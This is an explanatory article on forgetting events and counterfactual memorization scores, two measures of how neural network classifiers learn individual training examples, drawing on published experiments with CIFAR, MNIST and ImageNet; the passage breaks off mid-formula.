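# Forgetting events and counterfactual memorization: two measures of how a model learns individual training examples

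## What does it mean to ask how one training example was learned?

Forgetting counts and counterfactual memorization scores measure how a neural network learns a single training example. Most measures of a network average its performance over thousands of examples, but these two give each example, such as a photograph or a sentence, its own number. Researchers have used these numbers to look for wrong labels, to decide which data they can leave out, and to study how much a network's accuracy depends on memorization.

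### Training a classifier

The simplest setting is classification, in which a model called a classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates classification with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, frog and truck. A training example is one photograph with its label, and the training set is all the examples the classifier learns from.

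A neural network classifier has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. For each photograph, it computes a probability for every label and answers with the most probable one. The weights start at random values, and training changes them by gradient descent. The training program draws a small random group of examples, called a mini-batch, and computes a penalty, called the loss, for each example. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the example's label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the mini-batch's average loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and draws the next mini-batch. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training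 photographs, so an epoch with mini-batches of 100 takes 500 steps, and training often runs for dozens of epochs.

The loss is computed from an example's label even when that label is wrong, so if the network gives a wrong label a low probability, the loss is large and training pushes the network strongly towards the wrong answer. All examples also share the same weights, so a step that improves the answers on one mini-batch can worsen the answer on a photograph outside it.

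Training also depends on chance. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights, the order of the mini-batches, and any random alterations to the images, such as cropping. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different networks.

Four collections of labelled images recur in research on this subject:

- MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and is easy by current standards.
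- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes, which form 20 broader groups of five, so each class has far fewer examples.
- ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images.

### What an average leaves out

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the finished network classifies correctly. Test accuracy is the same share for a test set, which contains images from the same source that researchers kept out of training. The generalization gap is the difference between the two. An analogy from *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows why a test set is needed. One student memorizes the answers to past exams, and another learns the patterns behind them. If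 the new exam reuses old questions, the memorizer scores higher, so it takes new questions to tell which student can do the subject.

Neural networks do extremely well on the examples they were trained on. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10. It reached 100% training accuracy and between 86% and 89% test accuracy, depending on which standard training aids they used. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again. It still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

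A network can reach a perfect training score by finding real regularities or by storing 50,000 arbitrary answers. Statisticians long took a perfect fit as a sign that a model would do badly on new data. Yet networks can fit every training example and still do well on new data. Why they can remains a puzzle, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue that the currently popular explanations, which appeal to a preference for simple solutions, leave a gap.

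The experiment with random labels concerns whole datasets, but the same doubt applies to each photograph in an ordinary one. According to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), modern networks typically reach 95% to 100% training accuracy, often with test accuracy of only 50% to 80%. To get that close to 100%, a network must fit outliers and wrong labels too, because every large dataset contains some. Once it has, training accuracy can't distinguish a typical photograph from a mislabeled one, because both count as correct.

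*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) reports an average test accuracy of about 76% on CIFAR-100 over 100 runs of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Because the training and test photographs come from the same source, a network can reasonably be expected to misclassify roughly a quarter of the training photographs too if it had not trained on them. The average does not identify which ones.

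Average accuracy also doesn't show how much the answer on a single image varies from run to run. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. Yet one test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. Overall accuracy is steady because errors on different images are almost independent, so the variation largely averages out over the 10,000 test images.

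The same thing happens outside image recognition. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained models that predict whether a heart attack patient will die within 30 days. Models with similar overall accuracy gave the same patient materially different risks, and for neural networks, changing only the random seed could shift individual predictions about as much as drawing a new sample of training data. These results concern test cases, but the same caution applies to training examples. A claim about how "the network" handles one example is a claim about a training procedure, and a single run may be unrepresentative.

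### Three questions about one example

Asking how a network learned a given example can mean any of three things, and researchers have used the word "memorization" loosely for all of them. In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain that many papers treat the word as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting".

One question is how hard the example is to fit, meaning how many epochs pass before the network classifies it correctly and whether it continues to do so. Observing a single training run is enough to answer this, though the answer may be noisy.

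How hard a label is to predict from the other examples is a separate question. To answer it, researchers train networks without the example and then test them on it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this at scale in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. They trained 2,000 networks at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and recorded how often the networks correctly classified images left out of their training. Most images became predictable as the training sets grew, but some never did. Even networks trained on 90% of the data misclassified them, sometimes more often than guessing would, because the ordinary pattern in the data favoured another class. Jiang and colleagues looked through the worst cases and marked them as possibly mislabelled, ambiguous, or odd specimens of their class, such as a forest on fire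 or a bottle lying on its side.

Finally, one can ask whether the model needs that example in its training set to classify it correctly. To find out, one compares networks trained with the example to networks trained without it. If both groups classify it correctly, the other examples were enough, but if only the networks trained with it do, their success came from that example.

The answers to these questions often go together, so people confuse the questions, but the answers can differ. Suppose a network still misclassifies a photograph after training on it for a hundred epochs. The photograph is as hard to fit as an example can be, and its label may be unpredictable from the rest of the data. Yet deleting it from the training set would not make the network do worse on it, because the network already gets it wrong. Another network might learn a very peculiar image within a few epochs because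 nothing else in the data resembles it. That image is easy to fit, but the network depends completely on having trained on it to predict its label. Feldman's informal account of a memorized label combines two of the questions, since it requires that the network fit the example well and be unlikely to predict its label without having trained on it.

### Rare, mislabelled and complex examples

Examples can also be hard for different reasons. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between rare, mislabelled and complex examples. Rare examples come from a subgroup with only a handful of members in the dataset. Complex examples come from a subgroup that takes a more elaborate classifier or more data to learn than the rest. The paper defines complexity without mathematical precision and illustrates it with a mixture of MNIST and CIFAR-10,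 in which the CIFAR-10 photographs are complex and the MNIST digits are simple.

An invented class "cat" shows how the kinds relate to the three questions. Most of its pictures are ordinary photographs of cats with fur. Four deserve attention: a clear photograph of a tabby, the only hairless cat in the dataset, a dog that somebody labelled "cat", and a cat in a badly blurred photograph, one of many blurred animals in the collection. One would expect roughly the following, before measuring anything:

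| Picture | Kind | Hard to fit? | Can the other examples predict its label? | Does the model depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | Ordinary | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Hairless cat | Rare | Fairly | No, the other cats all have fur | Heavily |
| Dog labelled "cat" | Mislabelled | Yes | No, the other examples point to "dog" | Heavily |
| Blurred cat | Complex | Yes | Some of the time | A little, since other blurred cats help |

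The hairless cat and the dog get nearly the same answers throughout, although the cat's label is right and the dog's is wrong. A sensible person would keep the first picture and correct the label on the second. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that current work on memorization lumps unusual but valid examples together with errors, even though the two affect a model's fairness, robustness and privacy differently.

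Real datasets contain such errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious test labels, then showed each flagged image to five people. They counted a label as wrong when fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They found that 0.15% of MNIST's test labels are wrong, as are 0.54% of CIFAR-10's, including a frog labeled "cat", and nearly 6% of those in CIFAR-100 and in ImageNet's validation set. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels the program did not flag. They cover only test sets, but I see no reason to expect training labels collected the same way to be much cleaner.

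Real examples don't divide into these kinds as neatly as the invented pictures do. Of the 54 CIFAR-10 test labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as wrong, a majority of the five people agreed on a replacement label in only 18 cases. In 32 they reached no majority, so those images seem more like the blurred cat than the dog. Experiments on mislabelled examples usually avoid this difficulty by creating the errors, so that the researchers know which labels are wrong. Maini and colleagues, for instance, switched the labels of a random 10% of the examples to an incorrect class. But real mistakes are mostly systematic, since a person is more likely to label a tiger "cheetah" than "CD player", and a method that catches random errors may do worse on plausible ones.

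Each score starts from a different one of the three questions. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) introduced the forgetting count, which is the number of times in one training run that the network goes from classifying an example correctly to misclassifying it. The counterfactual memorization score, which grew out of Feldman's definition, is the average performance on an example by models trained with it, minus the average performance by models trained without it.

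## How are forgetting events counted, and what do they show?

A program counts forgetting events by repeatedly checking during training whether the network classifies each training example correctly. Toneva and colleagues presented this method in 2019 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They wanted to know whether a network forgets examples it has already learned even when its training data stay the same, and if so, which ones.

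### The definitions

The accuracy indicator of an example, acc(*t*), equals 1 if the network classifies the example correctly after training step *t* and 0 if it does not. Two kinds of event follow from it:

- A forgetting event happens when acc(*t*) > acc(*t*+1), so the network was right after step *t* and is wrong after the next step.
- A learning event happens when acc(*t*) < acc(*t*+1), so the network was wrong and is now right.

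An example's forgetting count is its number of forgetting events in the run. An example is unforgettable if the network first gets it right at some step *t\** and acc(*k*) = 1 for every later step *k*. An example that the network never gets right also has no forgetting events, but it is not unforgettable because it has no *t\**.

"Right" here means matching the label in the dataset. When a network's answer for the dog labelled "cat" changes from "cat" to "dog", this counts as a forgetting event, although a person would call it an improvement.

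The indicator also ignores how badly wrong an answer is. To recover some of that information, Toneva and colleagues use the classification margin. Before a network computes probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and the margin is

*m* = (logit of the example's label) − (largest logit among the other labels).

A positive margin means a correct answer. If the blurred cat gets a logit of 2 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", its margin is −3. An example's misclassification margin is the average of *m* over all its forgetting events, so it is always negative.

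### The counting procedure

Taken literally, the definition requires the network to classify every training example after every step. For CIFAR-10, with mini-batches of 100 and 200 epochs of training, that comes to 100,000 steps times 50,000 photographs, or five billion classifications. Toneva and colleagues avoid this by checking an example only when it turns up in a mini-batch, where the network has to classify it anyway. Their algorithm runs as follows:

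1. For every example, set the "previous accuracy" to 0 and the forgetting count to 0.
2. Draw a mini-batch.
3. For each example in it, compute acc, which is 1 if the current network classifies the example correctly and 0 if not.
4. If the previous accuracy is greater than acc, add 1 to the example's forgetting count.
5. Store acc as the example's new previous accuracy.
6. Update the weights using the mini-batch.
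7. Go back to step 2 until training ends, then return all the counts.

The previous accuracy starts at 0, so a wrong answer at the first check does not count as forgetting. Each check comes before the weight update, so a forgetting event means that the network got the example right, took a training step on it, and yet got it wrong roughly an epoch later, after hundreds of steps on other examples.

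Suppose that the blurred cat comes up eight times in a short run, with these results:

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acc | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Event | none | learning | none | forgetting | learning | forgetting | learning | none |

The cat has three learning events and two forgetting events, so its forgetting count is 2. Learning and forgetting events alternate, starting with a learning event, so the forgetting count can't exceed half the number of checks. In a run of 200 epochs, the maximum is 100.

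Checking an example only when it appears in a mini-batch gives a lower bound on its true number of forgetting events. If the network gets the example right at one check and wrong at the next, it must have gone from right to wrong at least once in between. But it can also go wrong and recover between two checks, and the procedure misses that event. If the eight entries above were the complete history and the program looked only at the odd-numbered ones, it would record 0, 1, 1, 1 and class the blurred cat as unforgettable. From the even-numbered ones it would record 1, 0, 0, 1, which contains one forgetting event instead of two. So the network has probably forgotten some of the "unforgettable" examples occasionally.

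The bound strictly holds only if every check uses the same version of the image. Toneva and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on randomly altered images, and the alterations included cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image. If the square covers a cat's head, the check may record a drop in accuracy that would not have occurred on the intact image.

Examples that the network never learns have a count of 0, which would rank them among the easiest in the dataset, although they are the hardest. Toneva and colleagues therefore treat them as forgotten an infinite number of times when sorting examples. This rule doesn't cover examples that the network learns late. A photograph that the network misclassifies for 190 epochs and then gets right for the last ten also has a count of 0, so it is classed as unforgettable. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *Unified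 Regularity Measures for Sample-wise Learning and Generalization*, noting that very easy and very hard examples can both have few forgetting events. They suggest also recording how many times the network classified each example correctly during the run.

### How much forgetting happens

Toneva and colleagues ran the procedure on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and permuted MNIST, which scrambles the pixels of every MNIST digit in the same way. For the digits they used a small network with 0.8% test error, and for CIFAR-10 a ResNet-18, a common image network, with 3.99% test error. They trained each with five random seeds and counted the examples that were unforgettable in all five runs. They found 55,012 in MNIST (91.7% of the training set), 45,181 in permuted MNIST (75.3%) and 15,628 in CIFAR-10 (31.3%). In CIFAR-100 they found 3,809 (7.62%).

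The two versions of MNIST have the same digits and labels, so the difference in forgetting comes from scrambling the pixels. This destroys local patterns such as the horizontal bar of a 7, and these networks work by detecting local patterns. An example's forgetting count therefore depends on both the example and how well the network's design suits the data.

The unforgettable CIFAR-10 photographs tend to show their subject plainly, such as a plane against a clear sky. The most forgotten ones are more unusual, such as a truck on a brown background. In CIFAR-100, the 36 most forgotten images all appear more than once in the training set under different labels. One picture is labeled "girl" in one place and "baby" in another. A network that gives one answer per picture can match only one of those labels at a time, and each training step on one copy pushes it away from the label on the other,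 so repeated forgetting is expected.

Some forgetting might happen by chance, since the weights change throughout training. To estimate how much, Toneva and colleagues made a copy of the network with the same starting weights. At each step they computed the original network's updates, shuffled them, and applied the shuffled updates to the copy. The copy's weights therefore changed by the same amounts as the original's, but in random directions. In the copy, examples had at most two forgetting events, and most had less than one on average over five seeds.

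This control rules out only some kinds of chance. A copy that receives shuffled updates never becomes a good classifier, so it has few correct answers to lose. The control doesn't reproduce the more worrying case, in which a network is already good but borderline on a particular photograph, and its answer changes according to which mini-batches came last. The similarity of counts across different seeds is better evidence that they are not noise.

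Toneva and colleagues also compared the counts with two other measurements, using the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. One was the number of presentations the network needed to first learn an example, which correlates with the forgetting count at 0.56. The network tends to learn forgettable examples later, but it learns many of them within three or four presentations, as it does unforgettable ones, and then forgets them. The correlation is also weaker partly because an example that the network first learns late in the run has few checks left in which it could be forgotten.

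The number of forgetting events has a correlation of −0.74 with the misclassification margin. The examples forgotten most often also tend to be the ones the network gets most badly wrong when it forgets them. This counts against the view that frequently forgotten examples lie close to the boundary between two labels.

### Removing the examples that a network never forgets

A small experiment suggested that a network may hardly need to keep training on examples it never forgets. Toneva and colleagues drew 5,000 CIFAR-10 examples with no forgetting events and 5,000 with at least one, and trained a network on the two groups in alternation, for 20 epochs at a time. During training on the forgettable group, accuracy on the unforgettable group barely fell. During training on the unforgettable group, accuracy on the forgettable group fell sharply, and by more than when they split the examples at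 random. Apparently, learning the forgettable examples is enough to retain the unforgettable ones, but not the reverse.

To test this, they ranked the CIFAR-10 training set by forgetting count, removed examples starting from the lowest counts, and trained a new network from scratch on the rest. With 30% of the examples removed, test accuracy was comparable to that of a network trained on the full set. With 35% removed, accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. When they removed examples at random instead, accuracy dropped quickly. Using forgetting counts, they could remove 50% of permuted MNIST, 80% of MNIST, and all the unforgettable examples in CIFAR-100, about 8% of the set.

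The ranking matters less in these results than it may appear, because every unforgettable example has a count of 0 and Toneva and colleagues break ties at random. On MNIST, removing 80% of the training set therefore means removing a random selection from the 91.7% of examples that are tied. The count separates a redundant pool from the rest of the dataset, but it doesn't show which examples in that pool matter more. *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) reports the same problem at a larger scale. About 110,000 images in its dataset had no forgetting events, so the count gave no basis for choosing 10,000 of them over the other 100,000.

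In another version of the experiment, Toneva and colleagues removed 5,000 examples at a time, each time choosing a block with a higher average forgetting count, and trained a network on the other 45,000. Performance mostly got worse as the removed examples' forgetting counts rose, but removing the most forgotten examples did less damage than removing ones forgotten somewhat less often. Toneva and colleagues suspect that some of the most forgotten examples harm the network because they are outliers or have wrong labels. That fits another of their tests, in which examples with deliberately wrong labels were among the most forgotten.

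Later researchers have repeated the removal experiment, usually as a baseline for their own methods. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, trained a ResNet-18 after removing between 30% and 90% of the data. Trained on all the data, the network correctly classified 95.30% of CIFAR-10 test images and 78.91% of CIFAR-100 test images. The table gives test accuracy after removal, in per cent.

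| Share removed | CIFAR-10, least forgotten first | CIFAR-10, at random | CIFAR-100, least forgotten first | CIFAR-100, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95.48 | 94.39 | 77.52 | 75.15 |
| 50% | 94.94 | 93.20 | 70.93 | 71.68 |
| 70% | 89.55 | 90.47 | 49.66 | 64.86 |
| 80% | 75.47 | 88.28 | 39.09 | 59.23 |
| 90% | 46.64 | 83.74 | 26.87 | 45.09 |

The original result holds up. Removing the 30% of CIFAR-10 training images that are forgotten least does not lower test accuracy. But accuracy is then only about one percentage point higher than after removing 30% at random, and when little data remains, the method does far worse than random removal. A network trained on the 5,000 most forgotten photographs classifies fewer than half the test images correctly, compared with 84% for one trained on 5,000 random photographs.

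Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, saw a similar collapse with other difficulty scores. They suggested that it happens because keeping only the hardest examples removes whole groups of ordinary ones that still appear in the test set. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested a version of this idea by removing the most forgotten examples first, instead of the least forgotten. At extreme levels of removal, networks trained on the supposedly least important examples did better than those trained on the supposedly most important ones, and random selection did better than either. An ordinary photograph of a cat is redundant when there are thousands of others like it, but not once they are gone, so the forgetting count measures how dispensable an example is within a particular training set.

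The point at which removing examples by forgetting order becomes worse than removing them at random depends on details of training. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNSEEN*, also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and with 70% of the data removed, the forgetting order still gave higher accuracy than random removal (93.22% against 91.04%). On ImageNet, it gave slightly lower accuracy with 30% removed (71.96% against 72.16%), and the gap widened as they removed more. The success on small datasets does not seem to carry over to a large one.

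The method also doesn't save much computing by itself, because getting the counts requires training on the whole dataset. Toneva and colleagues addressed this by using counts from a ResNet-18, which took two hours to train, to choose data for a larger network that took eight. Paul and colleagues found that counts from only the first few epochs identify a large share of the removable examples.

### Forgettable examples as support vectors

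Toneva and colleagues offer an analogy with the support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to explain why a network can do without so much of its data. A support vector machine separates two classes with a straight boundary, placed so that the margin, the distance to the nearest training examples, is as large as possible. Those nearest examples, called support vectors, alone determine the boundary, so one could delete every other example, train again and get the same classifier.

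A neural network has no explicit instruction to maximize a margin, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent does so anyway in a simple case. Their classifier is linear. It multiplies an input *x* by a weight vector *w*, and the sign of the result *w*·*x* decides between two classes. To keep the formulas short, they flip the inputs of the negative class so that a correct answer always means *w*·*x* > 0. When some *w* gets every training example right, the loss can always shrink further if *w* grows longer, so *w* grows without limit. The theorem describes its direction:

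*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + *ρ*(*t*),

where *ŵ* is the shortest vector for which *w*·*x* ≥ 1 on every training example, which is precisely the support vector machine's solution. The remainder *ρ*(*t*) grows so much more slowly than log *t* that it stops mattering.

This happens because of the shape of the loss. Once an example is on the correct side of the boundary, its pull on the weights shrinks roughly as e to the power −*w*·*x*. An example with *w*·*x* = 10 therefore pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one twice as far from the boundary, with *w*·*x* = 20. This ratio increases as *w* grows, until only the examples closest to the boundary affect the direction of *w*.

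On this reading, forgettable examples are the neural network's counterpart to support vectors, and unforgettable ones lie far from the boundary and can go. Toneva and colleagues put it cautiously, as an analogy, and there are several gaps between the theorem and their experiments:

- The theorem concerns linear classifiers, and a ResNet-18 is not one. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends the result to networks in which scaling all the weights by some factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. A ResNet-18, with its normalization layers and bias terms, does not meet this condition exactly. The extension also guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, which need not be the largest margin available.
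- The theorem describes plain gradient descent on the whole training set with a fixed step size. Toneva and colleagues used mini-batches, momentum, shrinking steps and randomly altered images. Soudry and colleagues note that a different training algorithm, such as the popular Adam, can lead to a different solution.
- Convergence is extremely slow. The distance from the maximum-margin direction falls as 1/log *t*, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for instance from ten thousand to a hundred million.
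- The theorem is about where training ends up, while a forgetting count records what happened on the way there.

The analogy also requires forgetting to indicate closeness to the boundary, and Toneva and colleagues cite the correlation of −0.74 between forgetting and the misclassification margin as support. This evidence fits the analogy poorly, because a support vector in the theorem is an example that the classifier gets right by the smallest amount, whereas the correlation shows that a network gets its most forgotten examples wrong by a large amount. Both could be true of the same examples if they end training just on the correct side of the boundary, but the margins at forgetting events don't show whether they do.

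The removal experiments only partly support the analogy between forgotten examples and support vectors. A support vector machine can be trained on its support vectors alone, so if the most forgotten examples were support vectors, a network trained only on them ought to do well. But a network trained on the 10% of examples forgotten most often does much worse than one trained on a random 10%. This may be because far more than 10% of CIFAR-10's examples are support vectors, and Toneva and colleagues do suggest that harder datasets have more of them. On balance, the analogy explains reasonably well why easy examples can be removed, but it is a poor guide to which hard examples to keep.

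### Forgetting within a task and between tasks

The word "forgetting" already had an established meaning in the field before Toneva and colleagues used it. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a network learns one task, then loses its ability to do it when trained on another. For example, in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into two tasks of 50 and trained ten networks for 100 epochs on the first task, then 100 on the second. Accuracy on the first task fell sharply as soon as training on the second began.

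In that setting, the old examples are no longer in the training data, so nothing corrects the network as it forgets them, whereas Toneva and colleagues train on every example once per epoch. They got the idea by treating each mini-batch as a small task, after which the network moves on to the next.

The two kinds of forgetting differ in how long they last. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one dataset continues training on a new one. For images that the network forgot at least once, they estimated that a correct answer became wrong with a probability of 2% to 5% per epoch, while a wrong answer became correct with a probability of 47% to 70%. The network therefore typically recovered within about two epochs. Fewer than 1% of images were learned, forgotten and never relearned. Daga and Ramu conclude that the two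 phenomena have little in common besides the name.

Forgetting during training on one task and forgetting after a switch between tasks are different processes, but they may well affect similar examples most. Hacohen and Tuytelaars found that the examples most likely to be forgotten after a switch were those the network had learned slowly, and slowly learned examples also tend to have high forgetting counts. The alternating experiment on CIFAR-10 falls somewhere between the two settings, because the network stopped seeing half of its data for 20 epochs at a time, even though both halves belonged to one task.

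### Variants of the count

Many researchers now check the whole training set at the end of each epoch instead of checking each example in its mini-batch. This tests every example on the same version of the network and lets researchers switch off the random alterations to the images during the check. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, a ResNet-110, and the counts correlated at 0.98. Daga and Ramu also counted at the end of each epoch. They found that 55% to 77% of images, depending on the network and dataset, had no forgetting events after the network first got them right.

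Other papers measure forgetting on examples outside the training set. Stern and Weinshall (2024), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, define the forget fraction of an epoch as the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly at that epoch but misclassifies at the end of training. Rising test accuracy can hide this forgetting. For example, a network that gains 10% of the test set and loses 4% improves from 70% to 76%. They found forgetting in all the networks they tested, even where test accuracy never fell. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar measurement on language models during fine-tuning. Of the benchmark questions that the final models got wrong, earlier saved versions had answered between 6.4% and 56.1% correctly.

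Forgetting events can also be counted for parts of an example. *Explaining Deep Models Through Forgettable Learning Dynamics* (Benkert, Aribido and AlRegib, 2021) studies networks that label each pixel of a seismic scan by rock layer, and counts forgetting events for each pixel. Its heat map of the counts shows that the frequently forgotten pixels lie mostly along the borders between layers.

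## How is counterfactual memorization defined and estimated?

Feldman's score compares models whose training set contained the example (IN models) with models whose training set did not (OUT models). A forgetting count can't show what the network would have done without the example, because it comes from a training run that includes the example throughout.

### The definition

Let *S* be the training set, (*x*, *y*) one photograph in it with its label, and *h* a classifier that comes out of training. Feldman defines the score as

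Pr[*h*(*x*) = *y*], with *h* trained on *S* − Pr[*h*(*x*) = *y*], with *h* trained on *S* without (*x*, *y*).

The first term is the IN accuracy on the example, and the second is the OUT accuracy. Both are averages over everything the random seed determines, with the dataset, network design and training settings held fixed. The score therefore describes a training procedure applied to a dataset, not a single trained network.

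Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A network can learn that label if the photograph is in its training set, but no network would predict it otherwise. If the IN accuracy is 0.98 and the OUT accuracy is 0.01, for example, the score is 0.97. An ordinary photograph of a tabby might have accuracies of 1.00 and 0.99, which give a score of 0.01. A photograph that the network never learns might also score 0.01, with accuracies of 0.03 and 0.02.

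The score is a difference between two probabilities, so it can range from −1 to 1. It usually lies between 0 and 1, because training on an example pushes the network towards its label and so rarely makes that label less likely. Feldman allows for negative values but doesn't expect them from most practical algorithms. There is no natural cut-off for counting a label as memorized. Feldman suggests a fixed threshold such as 0.5, and Feldman and Zhang later use 0.25.

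The score is also called label memorization, because it concerns the label and not the photograph's pixels, and self-influence, because it measures an example's effect on itself.

Rearranging the definition gives a useful consequence:

error of IN models = error of OUT models − score.

If OUT models mislabel an example 95% of the time, a training procedure can reduce its error on that example to 5% only if the example's memorization score is at least 0.90. Fitting a label that the rest of the data doesn't predict therefore requires memorizing it, and Feldman's long-tail theory of why networks memorize rare examples builds on this fact.

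### The average score is the generalization gap

Feldman also proves that the scores have a fixed relation to a much more familiar quantity. If the *n* training examples are independent random draws from one source, then

expected average score = expected training accuracy with *n* examples − expected test accuracy with *n* − 1 examples.

The proof averages the two accuracies separately. Averaging the IN accuracy over all the training examples gives the training accuracy by definition. When one example is removed from the dataset, the other *n* − 1 are still random draws from the source, and the removed example is a draw that the model has never seen, just like a test example. Averaging the OUT accuracy therefore gives the test accuracy of models trained on *n* − 1 examples. (Feldman's lemma, as printed, subtracts the two errors in the opposite order, which would make the average negative.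 The order above follows from the definition.) Removing one training example typically has a negligible effect on test accuracy, so the right-hand side is in effect the generalization gap.

With this identity, we can predict the average score without computing any individual scores. The ResNet-50 networks that Feldman and Zhang trained on CIFAR-100 reach about 76% test accuracy, so if they fit nearly all their training data, the average score must be about 0.24. In the experiment with random labels on CIFAR-10, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was about 10%, so the average must be about 0.9. But an average of 0.24 could come from a quarter of the examples scoring near 1 and the rest near 0, or from all of them scoring near 0.24, and we need the individual scores to distinguish these cases.

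The score is also related to leave-one-out stability, an older measure from statistics. Leave-one-out stability is the average absolute change in accuracy on each example when that example is removed from the training set. The average score therefore can't exceed it, and the two are equal when no score is negative. Statisticians have used stability to explain why some algorithms have small generalization gaps. If removing any one example hardly changes the result, the algorithm can't have relied much on individual examples, so a network with a gap of 24 percentage points can't be stable in this sense.

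### Why direct estimation is unaffordable

The obvious way to measure the score is to train many networks with the example and many without it, and count correct answers. If a network is right with probability *q*, the share of correct answers over *k* runs has a standard deviation of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*k*), so reducing it to σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, or about 100 for σ = 0.1.

All examples can share the same IN models, which train on the full dataset, but each of the *n* examples needs its own OUT models, trained without that example. This takes about *n*/σ² runs in total, or five million for 50,000 examples and an error of σ = 0.1. That estimate is high, since 25 runs per example are enough even in the worst case of *q* = 0.5, but that still leaves more than a million runs. One of Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50 runs on CIFAR-100 takes about four hours on a single graphics chip, so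 five million would take about 2,300 years. An error of 0.1 is also not small for a score that mostly lies between 0 and 1.

Nearly all of this work is repetition, because two datasets that each lack a different photograph share 49,998 of the 50,000. Yet each run provides information about only one example.

### Training on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang avoid the repetition by leaving out many examples at once:

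1. Choose a subset size *m* and a number of networks *t*. They use 70% of the training set for *m*, with 4,000 networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.
2. Draw *t* random subsets of *m* examples each.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each subset.
4. Run every network on every example in the full training set, and record whether it answers correctly.
5. For each example, sort the networks into IN models and OUT models.
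6. Subtract the share of OUT models that are right from the share of IN models that are right.

Each CIFAR-100 network trains on a random 35,000 of the 50,000 photographs, so it is an IN model for those 35,000 and an OUT model for the other 15,000. Each photograph has about 2,800 IN models and 1,200 OUT models among the 4,000. The two groups also differ in the rest of their training data, but because the subsets are random, these differences largely average out. A medical trial could work the same way if each patient received a random mix of many treatments. Comparing patients who got a treatment with those who didn't would give its effect, and the same patients could be used to study every treatment.

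A toy case with ten networks and two photographs shows the bookkeeping:

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the hairless cat? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Right about the hairless cat? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Trained on the tabby? | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
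| Right about the tabby? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All seven of the hairless cat's IN models are right, but only one of its three OUT models, network 6, is right, so its score is 7/7 − 1/3 = 0.67. The tabby also has seven IN models and three OUT models, though not the same ones. All ten are right, so its score is 7/7 − 3/3 = 0.

With so few networks, a single prediction can change the score a lot. If network 3 had also happened to classify the hairless cat correctly, the score would have dropped to 0.33.

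### How accurate the estimates are

Feldman and Zhang prove a bound on the error. Let *p* be the smaller of *m*/*n* and 1 − *m*/*n*, which is 0.3 for subsets of 70%. Then the mean squared error of each estimated score is at most

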